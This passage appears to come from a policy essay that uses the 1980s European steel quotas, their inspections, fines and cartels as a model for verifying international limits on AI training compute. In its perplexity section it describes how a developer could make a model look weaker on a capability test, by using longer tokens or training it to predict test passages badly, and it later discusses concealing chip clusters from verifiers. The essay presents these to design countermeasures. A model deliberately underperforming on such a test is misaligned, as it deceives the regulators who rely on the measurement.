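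A limit on FLOP applies directly to the training run, but it needs rules against splitting a run into smaller ones. Ten runs of 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would each stay under a limit of 10²⁵, and the developer might combine the resulting models. A quarterly allowance for all of a developer's training would prevent this, and would be more like a steel quota than a per-run limit is. A fixed number of FLOP also produces more capability as training methods improve.

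That last problem is the attraction of limiting capability. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The suggested measure, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

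perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, so a cap on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected such a limit to push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

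A developer can make a model look weaker on perplexity per token by using longer tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the values of −ln *p* add up to 500 for each. If the first model divides the passage into 250 tokens, its perplexity is *e*², or about 7.4. If the second divides it into 200 tokens, its perplexity is *e*^2.5, or about 12.2, so it could pass a limit that the first one fails. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens prevents this. It is harder to stop a developer from deliberately training a model to predict the test passages badly. The verifier would at least have to keep the passages secret and run the test itself.

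Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning has a parallel in steel. The 1980 rules let firms exceed their quotas for certain alloy steels, and the British government worried that producers would make more of these steels and flood its market. The Commission had to issue guidelines to makers of special steels and urge them to export less to Britain. Likewise, if a cap covers one route to a more capable model, developers will probably put more effort into the routes it leaves open.

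Perplexity is therefore a poor choice as the only limit in an agreement, though it could be a useful warning sign alongside others. A limit on chips is the best starting point because someone other than the developer can confirm it. A FLOP allowance could then restrict what the developer does with those chips, and capability tests could determine which safeguards a model needs.

### Who gains if past compute sets the allowance?

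Basing allowances on past use gives every existing developer something and avoids an argument about what each one deserves, but it also preserves their ranking. China would keep the same small share of the world's frontier AI chips after any uniform percentage cut. The United States could easily accept that, but China would have strong reason to refuse. Among companies, the largest developers would gain at the expense of newcomers, who would be in Alpha Steel's position but without its spare quota.

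The choice of base period is far more important for AI than it was for steel because developers' compute is growing. If a developer's compute has tripled since the base period, a cut of 30 per cent from the base would leave it with only 23 per cent of what it now uses. If the agreement used a more recent period to avoid this, developers that expected it could buy chips and start unnecessary runs to increase their allowance. The best defence is a base period that ends before anyone proposes the cap, like the one the Commission used in 1980. An agreement should also compensate developers that had voluntarily slowed down, or the prospect of a cap would discourage them from doing so.

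AI developers' past figures would also be less reliable. The levy gave steelmakers a small reason not to overstate their output in the base years, but AI developers have paid no tax on their training runs, and many have not published the totals. If larger past runs meant larger allowances, developers would have an incentive to exaggerate. A verifier could reject claims that exceeded the capacity of a developer's chips, but the developer might still report a year of answering users' questions as training.

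Transfers would let newcomers enter by buying allowances from developers that did not need them. The seller would still profit from having been early, so the agreement might reserve some allowances for new developers or auction them. The agreement would also need the rule from *Cockerill-Sambre*. If a cloud company passes part of its allowance to a customer, the register should credit the customer only for the period of the transfer, whatever their contract says. The verifier could then compare each company's use with a single number.

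## How breaches of the steel quotas were found and fined

The Commission could calculate every steelworks' quota in Brussels, but it had to send people to the works to check compliance. In November 1980, a British minister told Parliament that producers would file returns and that an inspectorate the Commission was recruiting would check them in detail (Hansard, 1980). National governments took little part. Britain's industry department employed no steel inspectors at the start of 1982 because policing the rules was the Commission's job (Hansard, 1983).

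### Returns, inspectors and electricity

Firms reported production and deliveries separately, and steel without proof of export counted as delivered inside the common market. Some of the forms were detailed. The European Commission's *Decision No 2030/82/ECSC* (1982), for example, required a monthly return of substandard steel deliveries, country by country, by the 25th of the following month. An inspector who had figures for deliveries and stocks could work out what a firm must have produced:

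production = deliveries + closing stock − opening stock

If a steelworks delivered 2,700 tonnes in a month while its stock fell from 1,000 tonnes to 800, it must have produced 2,500 tonnes. A return reporting 2,000 tonnes would understate its production by 500 tonnes.

This comparison can fail when a steelworks processes steel for another company, because that steel may never appear among the steelworks' own sales. San Carlo, a small Italian maker of reinforcing bars, left 1,000 tonnes out of its declared output for the last quarter of 1980, which it later said were part of its work for other firms. Inspectors established how much electricity the works had used, and in June 1981 San Carlo admitted the missing tonnes, according to Reischl. The same problem arises when a cloud company trains a model for a customer, because the model never appears among the company's own products.

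The inspectors worked for an auditing firm and brought engineers with them, some from other steelmakers. Rumi, the Italian firm that had complained about retroactive quotas, at first refused to admit them because a competitor's staff would see its business secrets. The Commission kept to its method, and Rumi gave way. Reischl reports that, by Rumi's own account, the checks then caused no special problems. Inspectors were at some works almost permanently. At Lucchini, another Italian steelmaker, they had been present continually since the end of 1980, as Reischl noted in Case 179/82.

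Checking the quotas cost far more than running the Levy Office, which had a staff of four. *Report drawn up on behalf of the Committee on Budgets* (Nord, 1981) records that the Community budgeted 11 million ECU for quota checks in 1981 (the ECU had replaced the unit of account). That was about 31,000 ECU for each of the roughly 350 steel firms, or 0.09 ECU per tonne of steel the Community expected to produce that year. The report doesn't give the number of inspectors or visits. If an inspector cost 50,000 ECU a year, an assumed round figure, the budget would have paid for about 220.

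### Who had paid by February 1983

A written answer in Hansard (1983) gives the number of firms the Commission had fined for each quarter, as known on 18 February 1983.

| Quarter of the breach | Firms fined | Days from the end of the quarter to the count |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 1980 | 2 | 779 |
| January to March 1981 | 4 | 689 |
| April to June 1981 | 7 | 598 |
| July to September 1981 | 9 | 506 |
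| October to December 1981 | 1 | 414 |

One of the first two had failed to declare its production and paid only 3,000 ECU. Some firms appear in more than one quarter, so the 23 entries cover 19 companies, 12 of them Italian.

The drop from nine to one probably has little to do with better behaviour. Further proceedings were still in progress, according to the answer. Four cases with known dates show how long proceedings usually took.

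| Firm | Quarter of the breach | Excess (tonnes) | Fine (ECU) | Days from the end of the quarter to the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Carlo | October to December 1980 | 2,007 | 165,570 | 590 |
| Lucchini | January to March 1981 | 5,488 | 411,600 | 437 |
| Thyssen | January to March 1981 | 3,851 | 288,825 | 437 |
| Boël | April to June 1981 | 2,581 | 193,575 | 512 |

The date of the Boël fine comes from a later Court of Justice document. None of the four fines came within 414 days, so a typical breach from the end of 1981 would still have been an open case at the Commission when the minister answered. Even the count of nine for the previous quarter may be incomplete.

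The rise from two to nine may mean that more firms cheated or that inspectors got better at catching them. Firms also had few examples of punishment to learn from in 1981, since the Commission issued all four fines in the table between June and November 1982.

### What an excess tonne cost

The 1980 decision set a standard fine of 75 ECU for each excess tonne of ordinary steel and 150 ECU for special steel. The Commission could charge more if a firm exceeded its quota by over 10 per cent or had done so before. Article 58 capped the fine at the value of the excess steel. Lucchini argued that a uniform rate ignored the circumstances of each firm, but Reischl thought the system needed a nearly automatic fine, so that no firm could hope to argue its fine down to a trivial amount.

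The Commission showed the Court that reinforcing bars were worth several times the standard fine. In the levy calculation for 1975, the average finished product had been valued at about 220 units of account, roughly three times the standard fine of 75.

A firm deciding whether to make another tonne cares less about the price than about what is left after paying for scrap, power and other avoidable costs. If a tonne of bars sold for 250 ECU and these costs were 200 ECU, the firm would gain 50 ECU, so a fine of 75 ECU would deter it only if the chance of paying was above two-thirds. Delay weakened the fine further. If the firm could earn 15 per cent a year on its money, 75 ECU payable after 590 days was worth about 60 ECU at the time of the breach, and the chance of paying had to be above 84 per cent.

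With inspectors permanently at the works, the chance of detection may well have been that high. The fine therefore needed expensive inspection to work. A fine at the treaty maximum, 250 ECU in this example, would have deterred the firm even with a one-in-four chance of paying it 590 days later.

San Carlo asked the Court to consider its actual profit per tonne. Reischl objected that margins vary too much between firms, and that a firm operating at a loss could then overproduce at little risk. He was right, because a firm can lose money overall and still gain from one more tonne if its fixed costs stay the same. But the Commission fined San Carlo only 82.5 ECU a tonne, less than it could have, because the firm was in financial trouble. A firm close to bankruptcy has the most to gain from extra sales, so this leniency reduced the fine for the kind of firm most tempted to overproduce.

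The surcharge for late payment was also low, at 1 per cent a month, which is cheaper than borrowing at 15 per cent a year. San Carlo asked for fifteen years to pay.

### San Carlo from breach to judgment

San Carlo's original quota for the last quarter of 1980 was 5,753 tonnes. The Commission raised it to 5,792 after learning that the firm's past production figures had left out some of its work for others. The firm made 3,165 tonnes in October, 2,194 in November and 2,439 in December. It had only 433 tonnes of quota left at the end of November, so it had a month's warning before it finished the quarter about 2,000 tonnes over.

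| Event | Date | Days after the quarter ended |
|---|---|---|
| San Carlo admits the missing 1,000 tonnes | 2 June 1981 | 153 |
| First formal letter, alleging an excess of 1,045 tonnes | 6 October 1981 | 279 |
| Second letter, alleging 2,045 tonnes | 30 November 1981 | 334 |
| Hearing | 21 April 1982 | 476 |
| Fine for 2,007 tonnes | 13 August 1982 | 590 |
| Judgment | 30 November 1983 | 1,064 |

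The first letter was out of date when the Commission sent it. It used the inspectors' original output figure of 6,798 tonnes, although San Carlo had admitted four months earlier to producing more, and it used the original quota rather than the corrected one. San Carlo pointed out the quota mistake within six days. The date given for the quota correction in Reischl's opinion, 23 November 1981, is probably a misprint, because San Carlo was already citing the new quota on 12 October.

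The firm's main defence was that it had exported 994 tonnes to Libya through an intermediary and so had not harmed the common market. Reischl answered that the quotas applied wherever the steel went, and that San Carlo had not reported the exports. But he thought the Commission would probably have granted a larger quota for the Libyan order if the firm had asked in time. He advised the Court to uphold the decision but left it free to reduce the fine. The Court of Justice's *Ferriere San Carlo v Commission* (1983) addressed the claims for annulment, a lower fine and time to pay separately.

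San Carlo's right to be heard accounts for little of the delay. The firm answered the first letter in six days and the second in fourteen. The Commission took 279 days to make a formal accusation and another 311 to impose the fine, and the lawsuit added 474 days.

Lucchini's case shows that better detection would not have solved the problem either. On 7 April 1981, a week after the quarter ended, the firm told the Commission by telex that it had exceeded its quota. Inspectors were already at the works. The Commission still waited 287 days to send a formal letter and 430 to impose a fine. Reischl gave Lucchini no credit for the telex, because the inspectors would have found the excess anyway. That reasoning holds only where inspectors see everything. Inspectors will not see everything under a compute agreement, so the agreement should reduce the penalty for a developer that promptly reports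 its own breach.

The Commission did not get much faster at fining breaches as it gained experience. It fined the Italian steelmaker Finsider for exceeding its quotas on 21 March 1990, according to the Court of Justice. The quota system had ended on 30 June 1988, so any breach was by then more than twenty months old. Finsider was still appealing in 1992.

### Klöckner's long dispute

By February 1983 the Commission had imposed fines of about 45.6 million ECU, of which the German steelmaker Klöckner owed 33.4 million. At the standard rate, Klöckner's fines correspond to about 445,000 tonnes over quota, or 81 times Lucchini's excess. The true tonnage may be lower if the Commission charged Klöckner more per tonne.

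Klöckner brought at least eight cases, which the Court of Justice decided in six judgments between July 1982 and December 1983. The first judgment, *Klöckner-Werke v Commission* (1982), dealt with Klöckner's claims that the Council had never properly approved the quotas and that the Commission had to guarantee each firm a minimum level of activity. Klöckner made both claims again in Joined Cases 311/81 and 30/82, *Klöcknerwerke v Commission* (1983). It also wanted exports left out of the quotas, but the Court refused, partly because exported steel could return to the common market.

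Klöckner also sought a larger quota on grounds of hardship. The Commission refused on 19 October 1981 and fined the firm nine days later. In the case that followed, Klöckner argued before the Court of Justice that the Commission had underestimated its capacity, broken a promise not to impose the fine, and ignored an emergency. By the last case, *Klöckner-Werke v Commission* (1983), Klöckner's only remaining argument was necessity, the claim that it had no choice but to break the rule.

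Klöckner-Werke did not escape payment altogether. In *Vereinbarung über die Zahlung von Bussgeldern durch die KLÖCKNER-WERKE AG*, Davignon told his fellow commissioners about an agreement on how the company would pay its fines. The agreement presumably dates from before he left the Commission in January 1985.

The dispute shows how a large firm can negotiate over a penalty that is meant to be fixed. The Commission could hardly bankrupt a major steelmaker to protect a scheme meant to keep the industry in business. The largest AI developers would have a similar advantage over a verifier that could only impose fines, especially if their governments depended on them.

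### Fines for a finished model

At the Commission's pace, a penalty would arrive long after the 67-day training run in the earlier examples had ended. The same cluster could complete four more runs in the 279 days before San Carlo's first letter, eight before the fine, and fifteen before the judgment.

A late fine could still help deter steelmakers from further breaches, because they had to overproduce again to profit again. An AI developer may need to break a compute agreement only once, since it can then sell access to the finished model for years or use it to help build a better one.

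A fine based on the amount of computing would also be far too small, so the fine has to depend on what the model is worth to the developer. The run takes about 26 million chip-hours, which would cost $53 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A fine of a third of that, similar to the standard steel fine, would be $18 million. Even a fine of the full $53 million would be small for a company that expected to earn $500 million from the model.

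The penalties in existing AI laws give an idea of how large fines could be, although these laws do not cap training runs. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. California's 2025 law on frontier AI set a maximum of $1 million per violation, a negligible amount for a company of that size.

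The AI Act also lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawal can stop the developer from continuing to benefit from the breach, which a single fine does not. It works best for a model sold to the public, because customers can confirm that the service has stopped. It is much weaker if the developer uses the model internally or a government has a copy. Ordering the developer to delete the model has the same weakness, since nobody can prove that no copies remain.

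Proposals for compute agreements pay more attention to preventing violations than to responding to them. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, four require an authority's approval before training, and four include kill-switches that disable chips. Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify how to respond when a verifier detects a violation, or what would make that response a deterrent.

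### Acting before the run is finished

Advance notice would let a verifier recognize a breach much earlier. If the only rule were a limit on total FLOP, the cluster in the example would run for about 18 days before breaking it at 10²⁵. If developers also had to announce large runs, an unannounced one would be a violation on its first day. The notice should state the chips, the start date, the planned duration and the planned FLOP, so that inspectors can compare it with what they find. The three to four weeks' notice that Erben and colleagues suggest would allow time for questions.

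Developers would object that a notice reveals their plans to competitors. The verifier could keep it confidential, though the earlier problem of a leak between hostile states would remain. Developers might also announce runs they never intended to carry out, to waste inspectors' time. A small charge per declared FLOP, refundable only if the verifier rejected the run, would discourage this.

Forecasts can also be wrong for innocent reasons. Lucchini blamed its excess on a modified rolling mill, which engineers had expected to run at about a third of capacity in its first month. The mill reached full output almost at once, and daily production rose from 409 tonnes in January to 667 in the third week of March. A developer that planned for 30 per cent utilisation and achieved 45 would likewise do 50 per cent more computing than planned in the same time. Reischl thought Lucchini could have cut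 production at its other two plants. A developer can correct an overrun more easily, because training software regularly saves the unfinished model, so the developer can pause at the declared total and file a new notice before continuing.

Inspectors on site could check that it did, but permanent coverage would need a large staff. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, many of which do no AI training. Keeping one inspector at each around the clock would take about five people per site, or roughly 1,700 to 6,600 in all. Some would need recent experience of running large clusters, so developers would probably repeat Rumi's complaint about competitors' engineers.

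The inspectors at Lucchini could watch the firm exceed its quota but could not stop it. Under a compute agreement, inspectors should be able to order the temporary pause discussed in connection with the coal crisis, with a hearing before it ends. San Carlo's replies suggest that a firm can answer an accusation in one or two weeks. A mistaken ten-day pause of 16,384 chips would cost about $8 million at the same assumed price. The agreement would need a fund to compensate developers who were paused by mistake, because inspectors might otherwise be too worried about the cost to order a pause.

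Suspending chip supplies would put pressure on a developer without anyone entering its building. The few companies that make advanced chips could stop the next delivery within days. But the developer could finish the offending training run on chips it already has, so the measure would do more to limit its growth than to stop the current violation. It would also have little effect on a country already cut off by export controls, and the chipmakers' own governments would be reluctant to lose the sales.

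Three of the eight proposals include an expiring licence, under which each chip would stop working or slow down unless it received a fresh code at regular intervals. If licences lasted fourteen days, a verifier could end a forbidden run within two weeks by withholding the next code, even if the operator had expelled its inspectors. The chips would have to resist tampering, and most chips already in use would lack the feature. There is also a serious political objection, which is that whoever issues the codes could shut down another country's hospitals and banks along with its training runs. If two rival states both had to sign each renewal, either could cause the same shutdown by refusing.

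## The steel industry as the regulator's source of information

Steel firms knew their own costs, order books and spare capacity, and the Commission learned about them mostly from the firms' returns and from their trade associations. An industry in this position can choose what to leave out. Its association can also give the firms' competitors the figures it gathers for the regulator.

Jean Monnet, the High Authority's first president, had seen governments do the first of these things during the First World War. Kaiser's *Transnational Practices Governing European Integration* describes Monnet's work on the Allied body that shared out merchant shipping. France supported its requests with detailed statistics, which British officials suspected were inflated. In March 1918 the British government asked its consulates in France about living conditions there, and they reported abundant meat and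 no shortage of butter. The consulates could contradict the statistics because they did not depend on French officials for information.

The High Authority had few such outsiders to ask about steel. Tony Rollman, its director for steel, had worked for the secretariat of the International Steel Cartel in 1935 and 1936. Kaiser argues that officials close to the industry continued the cartel's habits of cooperation inside the new institutions. Hiring from the industry gave the High Authority expertise but also brought in the industry's assumptions. The panel of furnace experts from large firms brought in those assumptions too.

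### The Ruhr's joint coal sales

The Ruhr's mining companies sold their coal collectively. West Germany, excluding the Saar, mined 54 per cent of the Community's coal in 1958, most of it in the Ruhr, so the joint sellers knew more about orders and prices than the High Authority did. Czierpka (2019) writes in *The Ruhr's mining industry and its power struggle with the High Authority* that the companies presented a united position and could usually influence the German government. After 1945 they avoided calling their arrangement a cartel.

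Article 65 of the treaty prohibited agreements between firms to fix prices, share markets or restrict production. The High Authority could authorize joint selling if it substantially improved distribution and did not give the sellers the power to set prices. To apply this test, it had to judge how well the mines could supply their customers if they sold separately. The companies that wanted to keep selling jointly had the best evidence.

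In 1956 the High Authority authorized three sales agencies to replace the central organization, but allowed them a joint office. The companies later asked to return to a single agency. The High Authority refused in 1960, and the Court upheld the refusal in *Geitling v High Authority* (Case 13/60, 1962). In 1963 the High Authority authorized two agencies. By the end of the decade, most of the Ruhr's mines had joined a single company, Ruhrkohle AG, which could lawfully coordinate their sales.

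Czierpka uses the dispute to challenge the common view that the High Authority was weak, arguing that it broke up the Ruhr's traditional structures even though the German government supported the industry. Czierpka's argument is fair as a judgment of the High Authority's legal power, but the dispute lasted about ten years, and splitting up the sellers did not give the High Authority its own source of information about the coal trade.

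### Eurofer and the stainless steel agreement

During the crisis Eurofer, the steelmakers' association, set up a committee for each main product and another for the firms' commercial directors. These committees helped the Commission look for solutions. The treaty provided for the Commission to consult associations about production and prices.

The Commission had to rely on this cooperation while preventing it from becoming a cartel. *Distribution of Power and Ordered Competition* (Carret, 2023) distinguishes ECSC rules that limited the power of cartels from rules through which officials organized production. Under the quotas, the Commission applied both kinds of rule at once. It told firms how much to produce and expected them to compete in other respects, while their managers met regularly to discuss the market.

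The quotas did not cover cold-rolled stainless steel, so its makers created their own. On 16 May 1986 eleven firms from eight countries, in a group called the Sendzimir Club, signed an agreement to limit deliveries. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 18 July 1990* (1990) describes its terms:

- Each firm had a percentage share of total deliveries to 17 European countries, and a separate limit for each country.
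- A firm that exceeded its limits paid 125 ECU a tonne in the first quarter and 250 ECU after that. The Commission's standard fine for special steel was 150 ECU.
- A firm that failed to declare a delivery also paid 250 ECU a tonne.
- Members deposited promissory notes or bank guarantees in advance.

Eurofer helped to run the scheme. On 16 September 1987 it gave the members a table dividing up the penalties for the first two quarters, 169 days after the second of them ended. In the quota cases described earlier, the Commission took between 437 and 590 days to impose a fine. The club had an advantage because its members had all agreed to the penalties and could watch one another's sales. A compute agreement could still require similar deposits, which would at least prevent delays in collecting a fine.

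Customers helped to expose the agreement. During 1987 the Commission learned of their complaints from the British press and the Portuguese government, and in April 1988 it inspected seven producers. British Steel, a club member, had already seen this risk. It contested a penalty by explaining that its customer might have complained to Brussels without the extra steel.

The Commission fined six firms a total of 425,000 ECU in July 1990. By February 1988 the club had already collected about 300,000 ECU from its own members.

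### The exchange of figures on steel beams

Producers of beams, the heavy steel sections used in construction, met in a Eurofer committee. From 1984 at the latest, some of them told one another how many orders they had received for delivery to each country. By 1989 they were circulating these figures weekly, along with quarterly figures for deliveries. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 16 February 1994* (1994) shows how the producers used this information.

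In July 1989 the French producer Unimétal pointed out that most of the others had cut their deliveries to France by 25 per cent while Spanish firms had increased theirs. In 1990 TradeArbed of Luxembourg accused the German firm Peine-Salzgitter of manipulating its Dutch figures. Members also compared each firm's orders with its later deliveries and asked for explanations when the two differed. They checked one another's declarations more thoroughly than the Levy Office could, but they did it to discourage competition.

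The firms also planned how to divide the French market in the last quarter of 1989. One draft set aside tonnages for Unimétal and two others, then split the remaining 31,875 tonnes a month according to past deliveries, as the Commission had done with reference production. Arbed's share was 28.4 per cent, or 9,052 tonnes. The plan was not enforced by fines, and some firms ignored it. British Steel delivered 11,623 tonnes in the quarter, although the final plan had allotted it 4,950.

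In February 1994 the Commission fined fourteen companies a total of 104.4 million ECU for exchanging data, fixing prices and sharing markets. British Steel's fine was the largest, at 32 million. Eurofer had broken the rules too, but the treaty allowed fines only on firms, and the Commission decided not to fine Eurofer's members extra for the association's conduct.

### Did officials encourage the firms?

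In both cases, firms argued that the Commission had known about their cooperation. The stainless steel producers had the better evidence. They had signed an earlier agreement on 13 January 1983. Four days later Davignon and Frans Andriessen, the commissioner for competition, warned Eurofer not to use the crisis measures as an excuse for cartels. By the end of the month Davignon's office had a copy of the agreement. In reply to the warning, Eurofer said that it would keep the Commission informed and that the Commission could decide whether its activities were lawful.

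The record of the 1986 agreement is less clear. Robert Scholey, the chairman of British Steel and president of Eurofer, wrote to Karl-Heinz Narjes, a Commission vice-president, that he had given Narjes a copy. Narjes replied that he could not remember receiving one, and that the Commission could not approve an agreement that broke Article 65. Another senior official had refused a copy in June 1986.

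The European Commission answered that firms could not avoid fines by informally telling officials what they were doing. They had to apply for authorization, and none had. A firm could promise the Commission to cut its own output, but firms could not make such promises to one another. But the Commission conceded that it had asked steelmakers to make certain agreements on other products. It kept the 1990 fines low because the firms might have misunderstood the rules.

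The Commission imposed fines in the beams case only for conduct after the quotas ended on 30 June 1988, and said it had found no evidence that officials knew of the cartel. Its legal position was strong, but its policy had encouraged the habits it was punishing. Until 1987 it had considered stable delivery patterns essential to restructuring the industry. In May 1990 a note on a beams meeting recorded that everyone wanted to return to "traditional delivery flows".

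The Court of First Instance, then the lower of the Community's two courts, mostly upheld the beams decision in 1999. In *Thyssen Stahl v Commission* (Case T-141/94), it accepted that officials' dealings with the industry after the crisis had made the meaning of normal competition somewhat ambiguous, but it did not excuse the cartel. According to a press release from the European Court of Justice, individual fines were cut by between 9 and 33 per cent, but a table from the same court shows British Steel's fine falling by 37.5 per cent, from 32 million to 20 million. The final sum was about 0.9 per cent of the 2.24 billion ECU that British Steel had earned from steelmaking in the three years to 1990.

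In October 2003 the Court of Justice dismissed six of the eight appeals, including Eurofer's. Arbed won its appeal, and the Commission adopted a new decision in November 2006. The Court of First Instance was still reviewing that decision in *ArcelorMittal Luxembourg SA v Commission of the European Communities* (2009), more than twenty years after the quotas on beams had ended.

### Misleading the regulator and informing rivals

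Selective reporting and collusion are separate problems. A regulator that receives incomplete figures from firms may set the wrong limit even if they compete fiercely, and firms that see one another's accurate figures may collude even when the regulator is well informed. The stainless steel and beams decisions document collusion but do not show that Eurofer gave the European Commission false statistics. However, each firm's weekly figures went to competitors, while the Commission noted that the papers Eurofer prepared for their regular consultations contained only general information.

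A regulator can deal with both problems by collecting detailed figures directly from each firm and publishing only totals. The European Commission did not object to totals, and the beams producers' papers suggest that having only totals would have made collusion harder. In a September 1990 note, Peine-Salzgitter called combined figures "(almost) useless for our purposes" because they did not reveal what individual suppliers were doing.

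The fewer firms a published total covers, the easier it is to work out each firm's figures. If the total for two developers is 600,000 chips, the one that holds 350,000 knows that its rival has 250,000. The verifier of a compute agreement may therefore have to combine more companies in each total, publish ranges, or delay publication until the figures are out of date.

The body that collects the figures also has to be independent of the firms. After the stainless steel decision, Eurofer suspended the circulation of individual companies' figures and said its office would be a neutral centre that issued only totals. But Eurofer's members could change the rules, as could those of the industry-run scrap agencies, and within four months, after discussions among the companies' presidents, it was sending out individual figures again.

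Defenders of the Commission's reliance on Eurofer can make a good case that it had to consult steelmakers. Officials had to forecast demand and set quotas for hundreds of firms every quarter, and few people outside the companies understood every type of mill and product. But this did not justify letting steelmakers see one another's orders, since Article 47 already allowed the Commission to question each firm separately. Even with economists' help, the producers at the beams hearing could not explain why they needed more than totals.

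### What AI developers can leave out

An AI developer knows how many chips it has, how efficiently they run and how much computing its latest training methods save. The savings are the hardest for outsiders to discover. If a new method halves the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP permits a model that would previously have needed 2 × 10²⁵. Even if the developer reported every chip and FLOP accurately, the regulator would not know that its limit had become half as strict.

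Developers also supply much of the evidence about how to design a limit, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they disagreed about perplexity. Such disagreement helps a regulator because each company has a reason to point out what the other omitted. The regulator would lose this benefit if developers first agreed on a position, as the Ruhr's mining companies did. It should take evidence from each developer separately and ask a trade association only for information its members do not dispute.

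### Auditors whom the companies pay

The White House Accord's six signatories must hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The timetable reflects that preference. According to the dates Stan reports, the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the companies' minimum internal standards, so an auditor could start work before its client had written the standards for the audit.

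Private auditors can be reliable. The High Authority employed them, including the firm that examined Leone's books, but it chose them and told them what to look for. An auditor under the Accord depends on the company it examines for its fee, its access and probably its next contract. It could still find serious problems, especially if it cared about its reputation with other clients. But a favourable report is weak evidence if the company can limit the scope of the audit or replace an auditor that asks difficult questions.

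Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest, since companies pay the auditors of their own accounts. The United States responded to the accounting scandals of the early 2000s by creating a separate board to inspect the auditors of public companies. A compute agreement could go further by having companies pay into a common fund and letting the verifier assign auditors for fixed terms. Auditors would then have no reason to please a company in the hope of being rehired. The verifier would also receive each report at the same time as the company.

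### Can competitors agree to slow down?

A joint slowdown by AI developers could be illegal even if its purpose was safety. Article 65 specifically prohibited agreements to restrict "production, technical development or investment" and allowed heavier fines for them than for other agreements. Article 101 of the European Union's main treaty, which contains its current competition rules, uses almost the same words. It exempts some agreements that bring wider benefits, but companies have to assess for themselves whether their agreement qualifies and prove it if challenged.

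American law also makes it hard to justify private agreements on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defense. A pause in training differs from a ban on bidding, and a court might treat it more leniently, but developers could not count on that.

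The suspicion is reasonable because if the leading developers agree to delay their next models, they also protect the income from their current ones and may keep prices higher. Outsiders could find it hard to tell whether the companies were pausing for safety or profit, particularly if they also discussed customers or release dates.

The Commission's 1990 distinction suggests a safer method. Each developer could make its own commitment to a government, which would check compliance without showing the developer's plans to its rivals. Developers may refuse to slow down unless their rivals do, so the government could collect the offers and announce a limit only when enough companies had accepted. A law that imposed the limit would be safer still, because it would not depend on an agreement among the companies.

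If developers have to meet, they need written authorization that states what they may discuss and when the permission ends. A government official should attend and keep the minutes. No official attended the meetings that led to the 1986 agreement, and the beams committee's final minutes were usually more cautious than the drafts. The end date matters because the beams producers kept dividing up markets after the public quotas expired.

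### Independent knowledge for the regulator

Government evaluators inside the companies could see information that developers would not volunteer. They would be most useful if the same team worked at several developers. If three companies achieved 40 per cent utilisation on the same kind of chip and a fourth reported 20 per cent, the team could ask the fourth to explain why, which an auditor with only one client might not think to do. The team would need a strict duty of secrecy, or it could become another way for rivals to learn one another's plans.

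Recruitment would be difficult because the people who best understand large training runs mostly work for the developers. A government could accept former employees but bar them from examining their old company, and could delay their return to the industry. It would also have to train some staff itself, so that not everyone had a background like Rollman's.

The evaluators could check what they saw against chip makers' sales records and power suppliers' bills. Chip makers have some stake in the outcome, since developers are their customers and Nvidia has signed the Accord. A chip maker's figures are more trustworthy when they match the records of the factories and memory suppliers it buys from.

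None of these suppliers knows how much a new training method saves, so the regulator also needs to run experiments. Renting 512 H100s for a week would cost about $172,000 at $2 a chip-hour. The regulator could then measure utilisation on a small cluster and test some published efficiency claims. These experiments would not reveal secret methods, and results from 512 chips may not hold for 16,000, but the regulator could better recognise an implausible answer.

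Customers and employees could fill some of the remaining gaps. In the stainless steel case, buyers complained because the agreement was costing them money. A secret training run may harm no one until the developer uses the model, so the regulator would have to depend more on whistleblowers.

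## Where steel and compute differ

In the disputes at Brescia, Leone and San Carlo, everyone knew where the furnaces were. A steelworks needs a large site, a heavy power connection and a steady flow of scrap in and steel out, so a dishonest owner could falsify the books but could hardly hide the plant. The owner of a few thousand AI chips may be able to hide the site where they are kept as well. The ECSC's experience is therefore useful for checking declared compute, but almost none of it helps with finding undeclared chips.

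### How large a cluster could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten expect verifiers to find most facilities with at least about 10,000 H100s, provided the owners do not try to conceal them. These sites are recognisable by their cooling equipment. That many chips fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers or large chiller plants that normally serve much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

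If the owner tries to hide the site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 chips would pass the European threshold in about three days. Sales records give only a loose upper limit on its size, because perhaps a million chips would still have no known owner after further tracing. Smuggling makes the records even less reliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025.

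*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends following chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret buildings. That works for new chips, but a verifier would still have to search for those already sold, using whistleblowers, intelligence, building permits and electricity records.

### Searching through electricity records

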